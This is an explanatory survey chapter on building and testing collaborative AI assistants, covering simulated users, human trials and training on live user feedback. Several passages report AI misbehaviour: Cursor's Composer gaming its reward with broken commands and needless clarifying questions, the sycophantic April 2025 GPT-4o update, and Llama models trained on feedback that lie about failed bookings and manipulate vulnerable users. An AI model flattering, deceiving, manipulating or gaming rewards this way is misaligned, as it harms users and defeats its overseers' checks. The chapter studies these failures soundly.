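An assistant can also learn to help without a simulated user or a guess about what the person wants. It can learn to increase the person's control over what happens next, an idea Du and colleagues applied to assistance in 2020. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with Empower, a method that trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

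The mathematical measure of control is the mutual information between the person's next action and the later text, meaning how much one tells you about the other. It can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself:

control from writing the next piece ≤ uncertainty about the next piece

When a programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it herself gives her almost no control over the result, so the assistant may as well type it. Empower takes existing programs, cuts each at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how probable the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^−η, where the designer chooses η. The assistant then learns to produce that continuation and stop.

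Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.50, each given the ones before it. The running products are 0.95, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. With η = 0.32 the limit is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4 the limit is about 0.06, so it would write the fourth piece too.

In simulated tests with Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, Empower nearly tripled the average success rate on hard coding problems compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same programs. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people use two assistants without knowing which was which. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion.

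| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted few suggestions from either assistant, but Empower interrupted them less and left them less to clean up. The main simulated results used η = 0.32, but the trial used η = 4 because people in a pilot study preferred it. A designer who relied only on the simulated programmer would have chosen a much more cautious assistant than people wanted.

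Empower suits work in which most of the text is routine and the person will make the important decisions anyway. It cannot evaluate those decisions, and it may suggest a mistake if the mistake is predictable. All the experiments used programming puzzles, and even the training programs came from Gemma rather than people, so Empower's value in ordinary software work is unknown.

### Checking for an assistant that exploits its simulated user

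An assistant trained with a simulated user may learn behavior that works only with that program. For example, if the simulated user always answered "Tell me everything you need" with a complete list of requirements, the assistant would learn to open every conversation that way and score well. A real person might reply "just write it", and the assistant would have no practice in handling that reply.

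The most direct check is to change the simulated user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* did this with scores from 0 to 100:

| User during the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with a role-playing user | Trained with an imitation user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Imitation, trained on separate conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

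If the developers had tested only with the role-playing user, the two trained assistants would have looked equally good. With an imitation user, the first assistant's gain over the untrained one falls from 20 points to 12, while the second assistant's gain stays above 20. Scores can be compared only within a row, because some users are harder to satisfy than others.

The first assistant gained 12 points with an unfamiliar simulated user, but people in the trial liked it no better than the untrained one. This may be partly because the trial covered only writing tasks. The assistant may also have learned to tailor its answers to the language models that scored it. When three other models judged it on a set of real tasks, it beat the untrained assistant in only 55% of comparisons. Developers should therefore keep some judges, as well as some simulated users, out of training.

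Several further checks follow from the experiments:

- Run longer conversations. With the imitation user, the gap between the two kinds of trained assistant widened as conversations went on. With the role-playing user it barely changed, so that test would have missed it.
- Compare the simulated user's approval with the hidden goal. If approval rises during training while results stay the same, the assistant is learning to make a good impression.
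- Pair the assistant with partners from other training runs. In one of Woodward and colleagues' tasks, each pair of programs had its own habitual first move, which meant nothing to a partner from another run.
- Look at what the person can still do. An assistant that does more of the work may be helping, or it may be getting in her way, so the test should include how well she does alone.
- Read the conversations with the highest scores, and look for a phrase or question that appears whatever the task is.

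If an assistant fails these checks, more training with the same simulated user will probably make it worse. The developer can retrain the simulated user on new conversations between people and the current assistant, since a model of how people answered an older assistant becomes less accurate as the assistant changes. The developer can also start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continue it for only a few turns, so the simulated user has less time to drift from how people behave.

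## Testing an assistant with real people

An assistant can pass every check with simulated users and still be of little use to real people. Someone has to test it with people before release, in a trial that could show that it doesn't help them.

### How far simulated users mislead

Two research teams measured the gap in 2026 by replacing the simulated user with real people. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests. The customer gets written instructions about what to ask for, the agent uses software tools to change bookings or orders, and a program checks the final state of the database.

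In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 airline and shopping tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose language models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers were easier to serve because they tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent got something wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a customer.

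A simulated user can make an agent fail more often without being more realistic. Naous and colleagues trained a user model on real conversations and found that it lowered GPT-4o's success on coding and maths, which they took as a sign of realism. On τ-bench, it also lowered success below the rate with human users, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the model's trouble with complicated instructions. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. On Zhou and colleagues' 100-point index of resemblance to people, the model scored 62.0, while GPT-4o scored 71.2 as a simulated user. The best simulated user scored 76.0, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

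The errors can also run in both directions and partly cancel. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the individual levels were much further apart:

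| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose them. They picked tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and a few more runs might have included some successes. This selection doesn't explain the gap on the moderate tasks.

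The average also hid differences between groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a simulated user that has only one way of writing can't reveal such a difference.

Some failures happen because the simulated user breaks its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) lists leaking information, inventing facts and stopping early, all of which change the task without changing the score the agent can earn. The benchmark scores the simulated user separately from the agent, but it measures whether the simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person.

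Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of an assistant cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with them, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. The tester should report whether people and simulated users rank the assistants in the same order. The study's participants were role-playing, mostly in English and in one country, so the gap between simulated and real users may differ in size for people with a real problem to solve.

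### Choose what to compare

Suppose a company wants to know whether its travel-planning assistant helps. It could run a trial comparing four arrangements. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| Arrangement | Quality of the plan | Traveller's time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 50 minutes |
| Assistant alone, given only her first request | 70 | 2 minutes |
| Person and assistant | 76 | 30 minutes |
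| Person and a human travel planner | 82 | 35 minutes |

With the assistant, she scores 16 points more than she does alone and saves 20 minutes. Most trials make only this comparison. But the assistant would have scored 70 by itself, so the conversation added only 6 points and took 28 minutes of her time. It was worthwhile if she values a minute at less than about 0.2 points. The human planner's result shows that an assistant that interacted as well as a person could gain another 6 points.

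Testers often leave out the condition in which the assistant works alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with generative AI, includes 451 experiments that compared the pair with people alone, but only 54 of them make it possible to compare the pair with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The human helper is expensive and is the least essential of the four conditions, but without one it is hard to tell whether a score of 76 is good.

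### Choose what to measure

To measure the quality of the joint result, researchers could ask each traveller to list what she wants before she starts planning. Judges could then score the plans against her list without knowing who made them. The list leaves out anything she discovers she wants while planning, so she should also rate the finished plan.

A test of an assistant has to count the work it leaves unfinished. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing agents that share a workspace with a person, reports how often a team delivers a result separately from how good the delivered results are. With a simulated user, the best collaborative GPT-4o agent scored 0.667 on the travel plans it delivered, against 0.591 for a GPT-4o agent working alone. But it delivered only 73.5% of its plans, against 87.3% for the solo agent. If undelivered plans count as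 zero, the collaborative agent averages 0.49 and the solo agent 0.52. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation still favours collaboration, 0.64 to 0.57.

Testers should time people rather than ask them how much time an assistant saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a trial by METR, with early-2025 tools, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. People can also underestimate the gain, as in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot on a small self-contained task, where users finished 56% faster but guessed about 35%. The measured time should include reading, checking and repairing the assistant's work.

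**Corrections.** Few corrections might mean that the assistant made few mistakes or that nobody noticed them. The tester can plant some known errors, such as a museum that is closed on the chosen day, and count how many of them people catch. In the hotel example, the person had to notice at least 78% of wrong bookings for booking first and letting her cancel to be better than asking. If travellers catch only 60% of the planted errors, that assistant should ask before booking.

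To test whether the traveller understands the plan, the tester can ask her after the session to explain why it is arranged the way it is, or to adapt it herself when a train is cancelled. Someone who approved everything without reading it will struggle. Measuring how her skills change over months requires a longer study.

**Satisfaction.** How an assistant felt to work with partly determines whether people use it again, so satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace the other measures. The ratings also have to come from people. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall quality higher than people did by 18% of the rating scale, and its human-likeness by 55%, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

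An automatic check of the result can't safely replace people's judgement either. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those τ-bench scored as successes. The people weren't always right, since a customer may not know that the agent broke a company rule. When people and the automatic check disagree, somebody needs to read the conversation.

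### Score the whole conversation

In July 2026 Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argued that single replies, which RLHF raters compare, are the wrong unit to score for assistants that work alongside people. They propose to maximise the expected value of

sum over every step t of r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; everything that happened before t)

where xₜ is the situation, hₜ what the person does and aₜ what the assistant does. This is close to the joint return of an assistance game. The main change is that the reward can depend directly on the history, so the same reply can be worth more or less according to what the person has come to expect.

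In one example, a programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly at first, checks them more after finding errors, and checks less again once the assistant has been right for a while. An assistant that sounds sure of everything may win comparisons between single replies and still leave her worse off.

Suppose an assistant gives 50 replies and 5 contain a bug. A confident version gets an average rating of 8 per reply. After a run of good code the programmer mostly stops checking, and 4 bugs survive. Another version says when it is unsure, which raters find slightly annoying, so it averages 7. But she checks the replies it flags and only 1 bug survives. If each surviving bug costs 30 points, the totals are

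confident: 50 × 8 − 4 × 30 = 280

flags doubts: 50 × 7 − 1 × 30 = 320

The confident version would score higher in a test of single replies. The test would not detect the harm, because the harm comes from what the programmer stopped doing.

Chen and colleagues call a collaboration complementary when both acting produces a greater reward than either acting alone. They define this for a single step, which is awkward for a trial because a clarifying question may achieve nothing when the assistant asks it but save an hour later on. Testers should apply the definition to whole sessions, as the table of travel plans does, and make the sessions long enough for people's trust to change. Chen and colleagues' position paper grew out of a workshop with 70 participants and reports no trial of an assistant trained this way. They also acknowledge that a system rewarded for later results might learn to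 manipulate the user's beliefs or trust.

Shao and colleagues count the messages in which the person and the agent each take the initiative, then calculate how evenly the initiative is shared, from 0 if one side takes all of it to 1 if both take an equal share. The score describes how the two work together, and a higher score is not necessarily better. Travel planning scored 0.88 and data analysis 0.74, but people were happier with the data analysis, where the agent did most of the coding while they thought of new questions.

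### Assign people and tasks

People differ a lot in how well they plan a trip. A within-person design removes much of this variation by having each participant work under every condition, so the tester can compare the same person's results across conditions. In the travel trial, each participant would plan one trip alone, one with the assistant and one with the human planner. Testing the assistant alone doesn't require a session, since the tester can send it the first request the participant wrote.

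People get faster with practice, which can distort a comparison of their times with and without the assistant. Suppose the assistant saves 5 minutes, and practice makes any second trip 8 minutes quicker to plan than the first. If everyone works alone first, the assistant appears to save 13 minutes. If half the participants start with the assistant, it appears to slow that half down by 3 minutes, and the average saving across both halves is (13 − 3) / 2 = 5 minutes, the true saving.

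Three conditions can come in six orders, and the tester should randomly assign equal numbers of people to each order. The tester should also randomize which destination goes with each condition, because an easy city may make its condition look better than it is. A practice round, like the one in the Minecraft trial, also helps.

Balancing the order doesn't help if one condition changes how people behave in the next. A traveller who learns from the assistant to check museum closing days will plan better alone afterwards, which makes the assistant look less useful than it was. If the tester expects this, it is safer to give each person only one condition and recruit more people.

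Some people will refuse to work without an assistant, even for a test. METR (2026) repeated its programming study with newer tools and estimated that AI cut completion times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed people up, but that the study can't show by how much, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. According to an O'Reilly article, the keenest users would no longer work without AI, so their work with and without it couldn't be compared. A tester should record who declines and which tasks people hold back. Where hardly anybody will work unaided, comparing a new assistant with the previous version may be the only fair test left.

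### Decide how many people to recruit

For a comparison within people, the approximate number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the average difference the tester wants to detect, divided by the standard deviation of the differences between people. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding one that exists.

Suppose the gain from the assistant varies between travellers with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company cares about an average gain of 10. Then d = 0.5 and

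n = 7.84 / 0.25 = 31.4

so the trial needs 32 people. The formula treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from the data raises the number to 34, and using all six orders equally often makes it 36. If a sixth of recruits might drop out, the company should recruit about 44.

Testing each person in only one condition would take far more people. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the same difference would take about 63 people in each of two groups, or 126 in total.

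Halving d multiplies n by four, so small effects need large trials. This matters when comparing the pair with the assistant alone, the comparison that testers most often omit. In the example, the pair beat the assistant alone by only 6 points. If those differences also have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.3 and the trial needs 88 people. A trial with 36 would have only about a 44% chance of detecting the difference. The Minecraft trial's 16 people were enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.7 standard deviations.

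The sample size is the number of people tested, however many messages each one sends. If 36 travellers each send 20 messages, the tester has 36 independent sources of evidence about travellers, because one person's impatience affects all 20 of her messages.

### Write the plan down first

A tester who measures quality, time, corrections, understanding and satisfaction has five chances of getting a false positive. If the assistant has no effect and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one result is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A preregistered plan, like the one for the 76-person trial of clarifying questions, reduces this risk. It should specify the main measure, the number of people, the rule for excluding anyone, and the analysis.

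The plan can include other measures as long as the report labels them exploratory. The plan should also specify what result would count against the assistant. For the travel company, this might be that travellers working with the assistant score no better than the assistant alone, or that travellers catch fewer than half the planted errors.

### What trials find about pairs

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly on older systems that classified or predicted. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

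Their 2026 update covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones.

| Comparison | Average difference in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair of person and assistant does better than about 70% of people working alone, but better than only about 36% of results from whichever of the two is stronger alone. For example, if a person scores 60 alone, an assistant scores 90 alone, and they score 80 together, the pair's score is 20 points higher than the person's but 10 lower than the assistant's.

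Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. People also gained more over working alone when the AI was better than they were at the task, and when it gave explanations. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, which is a reason to recruit the people who will use the product. These associations come from comparing experiments that differed in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating them as causal.

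Some caution about the averages is warranted too. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the loss against the better performer from 0.35 to 0.20. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts what a particular assistant will do.

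*Collaborative Gym* looks more favourable to interaction. In its trial, 99 real users completed 150 tasks with a GPT-4o agent that could ask questions and edit shared documents with them. They compared the results with those of an agent that had only the initial request.

| Task | Joint result preferred | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 86% | 3.78 |
| Analysing a table of data | 74% | 4.06 |
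| Writing the related-work section of a paper | 66% | 3.06 |

Users judged the results and may have favoured work they had helped to make. They usually preferred the joint version of the related-work section, but were close to neutral about writing it, because they had firm ideas about the literature and had to guide the agent step by step. The researchers found communication failures, such as not reporting progress, in 65% of all sessions.

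Changing how people and the agent took turns also affected satisfaction more than results. Twenty professionals tried two versions of the same agent, one that made them alternate with it and one that let both work at any time. For travel planning, satisfaction was 3.55 with the first version and 3.95 with the second, while the performance score rose only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Will better agents make interaction unnecessary?

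If an assistant does better alone than with a person, the person is making the work worse. As models improve, this should become true of more tasks, and researchers' work on questions, corrections and models of people would then be wasted. The meta-analyses support this argument. The 2024 one found losses specifically where the AI was stronger than the person, and after two years of more capable models, the average was still a loss.

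But an experiment can measure the AI alone only if the AI can do the whole job from the description it receives. That favours tasks with a clear goal and a shared standard, such as a diagnosis with a known answer, where a person has little to tell the assistant about the goal. In *Collaborative Gym*, where users had preferences and expertise that were missing from the request, the agent working alone lost most comparisons. Its models date from 2024, and a current one might guess better or do more with the first message, but it still couldn't know that a traveller is afraid of flying unless it had access to that information.

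Chen and colleagues respond that research on interaction complements research on autonomous systems, because a growing share of work involves both people and machines. Their response is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of that work will need a person in five years.

To help find out, the travel company could add a fifth condition in which the assistant gets each traveller's complete list of wishes and works alone. Suppose it then scores 80, compared with 70 from her first request and 76 from the conversation. The assistant would have lost 10 points for lack of information, and the conversation would have recovered 6 of them. The company should then work on getting that information from her more efficiently, perhaps with a few good questions at the start, and leave the planning to the assistant. If the complete list made no difference and the pair still did better, she would be contributing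 skill or judgement, which a stronger model is more likely to replace than information about her wishes.

Greater capability therefore weakens the case for working side by side more than the case for asking people what they want. It hardly affects the case for letting people stop the machine, but average scores are a poor measure of that benefit. Suppose that having a person review every action lowers quality by 1 point per task and prevents one loss of 5,000 points in every 1,000 tasks. The review is worth having, but a trial with 36 people would probably not include a task where it prevents such a loss.

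## Learning from users after release

A trial with a few dozen people misses rare failures and unusual users. Both appear once an assistant is released, and its developer gets far more evidence than any trial provides, as people rate replies, edit drafts, rephrase requests and stop agents mid-task. Using this evidence fits the programme's claim that a machine should keep learning what people want while it works. But the assistant can also influence the people whose reactions train it.

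### What follow-up messages contain

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of messages, users retried an earlier request with feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1% of messages were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback.

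Jin and colleagues turn these complaints into training data. When a user asks for statistics, for example, the model rewrites its previous reply to include them. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The program also summarises each user's past conversations, so the model can learn that one person likes numbers and another likes analogies.

An AI judge compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, won 32.5% of comparisons, and the trained model won 52.0%. Ten people each judged 50 turns, and they preferred the trained model to the starting one 72.6% of the time.

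Much of this depended on a filter. Users' feedback is often careless or contradictory, so the team discarded low-quality examples, including rewrites that a reward model scored below the original. Without the filter, training gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test. The reward model was trained on other people's judgements, so those judgements helped determine which users' feedback was kept. The team also used stored conversations and had Llama regenerate the assistant's side, so the users had reacted to replies other than Llama's. The experiment shows that ordinary conversation contains usable feedback, but not what happens when a model's behaviour affects the feedback it gets next.

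### A model updated every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does train on reactions to its live product. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how it updates Composer, its coding model:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records what they do with its suggestions.
2. A program converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. An edit that stays in the code counts in the model's favour, for example, and an annoyed follow-up counts against it.
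3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to earn more of these rewards.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, which check that it hasn't become worse at coding.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards then reflect how the version in training behaves, rather than an older version that behaves differently. In a randomised comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or error margins. The gains appear small but real, and the method avoids the errors of simulated users.

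Learning from users after release can also go wrong. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, even when the request was clear, because the reward never penalized it for code it didn't write. The Minecraft assistant learned to stand still for the same reason. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

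Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. That holds only for failures people can see. If nobody finds a bug for a month, the edit stays in place and is rewarded as a success.

### Reading interruptions and approvals

When agents work for many minutes at a time, developers can also learn from how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead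 of checking every step.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is some evidence that it asks when it is unsure, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask at the wrong moments. The most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude itself, were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
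|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

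People may interrupt an agent because it has already helped enough or because they have changed their minds, so a developer who treated every interruption as a complaint would punish the agent when it had done nothing wrong. The overall count is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, but among customers, more experienced users interrupted more often.

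Approvals are weaker evidence still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command, although they rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 5% chance that a command is dangerous. Even if people always approve safe commands, an approval lowers that chance only to

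0.05 × 0.864 / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 1) = 4.3%

The testers weren't working on their own code and may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, an automatic check approves or blocks actions by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans. The February figures therefore come from people who had to choose to stop approving each step. Under the new default, a lack of objection is even weaker evidence of what a person wants.

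### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the best-known failure of learning from users, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

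The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid reply scores 8 on the main reward and 4 on user ratings, while the flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 6.8 to 6.2. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

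The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of the tests the company required before release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it. The user trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same evidence that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

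OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it helps less if the assistant changes their standards, because they may stay satisfied.

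### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how far training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. They used simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings in which the tool fails, advice to somebody considering a harmful act for the first time, and political questions. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved well in nearly all of these settings before this training.

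Each round of training began with thousands of conversations. A language model playing the user rated the replies on a 10-point scale. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the assistant more likely to behave as it had in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to behave as it had in the thumbs-down ones. The next round used the updated assistant.

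Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When the booking tool failed, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Users couldn't see the error, so they rated the false claim higher than they would have rated an honest report of the failure.

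Every user in that first experiment rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the team mixed two kinds of simulated users. Background notes implied that one kind was gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the other was independent. Even when only 2% of users were of the first kind, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to act normally with everyone else.

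An assistant that can tell users apart can get higher ratings by targeting even a small vulnerable group. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 7. Giving everyone good advice then gets an average rating of 6.94, and encouraging everyone gets only 2.14, but encouraging the vulnerable users and advising the rest gets 7.04. Personalisation gives the assistant the information it needs to do this. The team's online summary, *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, suggests that the number of vulnerable users in the data matters more than their share. If so, the risk is greater for a popular service than for a small one.

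Mixing in standard harmlessness training rarely helped, even when it made up most of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, presumably because the test questions didn't resemble messages from vulnerable users.

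These results show that the incentive exists and that ordinary training can lead a model to act on it, but they don't measure how often real users would reward such behaviour. The researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. Still, their argument requires only that a small group of real people sometimes reward what harms them, which is plausible.

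Work from 2026 makes it more plausible that AI systems can manipulate users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. These advisers raised the odds that people would choose the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated them as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise choose badly, a fivefold rise in the odds brings that to 56%. But the researchers gave the advisers this objective directly, so they didn't test whether an AI would learn it from feedback. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people complied more when a message appealed to authority or emotion, and that some effects persisted a week later. The results suggest that vulnerability depends partly on the situation, so developers can't rely on identifying a fixed group of people to protect.

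### Rewarding approval and rewarding results

The failed booking is a good test of Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that an assistance game removes the motive to deceive. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show scores for the result, one based on what the traveller wanted before the conversation and the other on what they wanted after it.

| Reply | Her immediate rating | Result, by her original wish | Result, by her wish afterwards |
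|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the flight is booked | 9 | −10 | −10 |
| Admits the failure and suggests another site | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Persuades her not to travel | 7 | 0 | 8 |

Training on the user's ratings favours the lie, while scoring the result by what she originally wanted favours the truth, because if she is told the truth she can still book elsewhere. The claim therefore holds here only if the reward depends on what actually happened and not on her rating.

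After release, developers can't look up a user's goal the way a training program can look up a simulated user's. They have to rely on evidence of the result, such as a record in the airline's database, code that is still in place a month later, or a complaint the following week. This evidence is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but each kind leaves something out. The assistant could also treat a rating as evidence about the goal instead of as the reward. If a user who couldn't see a booking error gave a thumbs-up, the assistant would then learn nothing from it about whether the booking exists.

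Even a perfect measure of results for the user removes only the AI's motive for deception that makes her worse off. If she would react badly to true information, hiding it could improve the result, as Garber and colleagues found in the off-switch game. A designer who wants honesty in such cases has to require it separately.

The last column shows another gap. If the score is based on the wish she ends up with, persuading her not to travel scores highest, even though the assistant caused that wish.

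### When the assistant changes what people want

A preference shift occurs when an assistant's behaviour changes what a person wants. Russell recognised this danger, but the basic assistance game can't represent it because the hidden goal θ is constant. If θ can change, "satisfy her preferences" can mean at least three things.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan her free evenings for a month. The assistant considers guitar lessons, short videos and a choir. The table shows how she values each plan now, how she would value it after following it for a month, and how she would value it if she understood all three plans and had time to reflect.

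| Plan | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Considered preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lessons | **8** | 6 | 7 |
| Short videos | 3 | **9** | 2 |
| Choir | 4 | 7 | **8** |

The best plan depends on which of her preferences the assistant follows. Her earlier preferences favor the guitar, but then she would not discover that she loves singing. Her later preferences favor the videos, because she gets used to them and comes to want more. Her considered preferences favor the choir, but nobody can observe those. The assistant would have to guess them, and a confident wrong guess would in effect overrule her.

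Existing methods already choose among these readings, usually implicitly. According to an analysis by Micah Carroll and others, summarised in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), learning from demonstrations serves the preferences people had early on, RLHF serves their judgement after the interaction, and recommender systems serve immediate engagement. Carroll's group also proposed a cautious rule that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. If doing nothing is worth 5 by every standard in the example, the rule permits guitar lessons. Adding one more possible future self who would value the lessons at 4 would rule them out, leaving only inaction.

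Questions influence preferences too, so an assistant can't avoid the problem by asking a user what she wants. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than its matching death rate. They also cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. An assistant has most reason to ask in those cases, so its wording matters most there.

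### The constructive-alignment proposal

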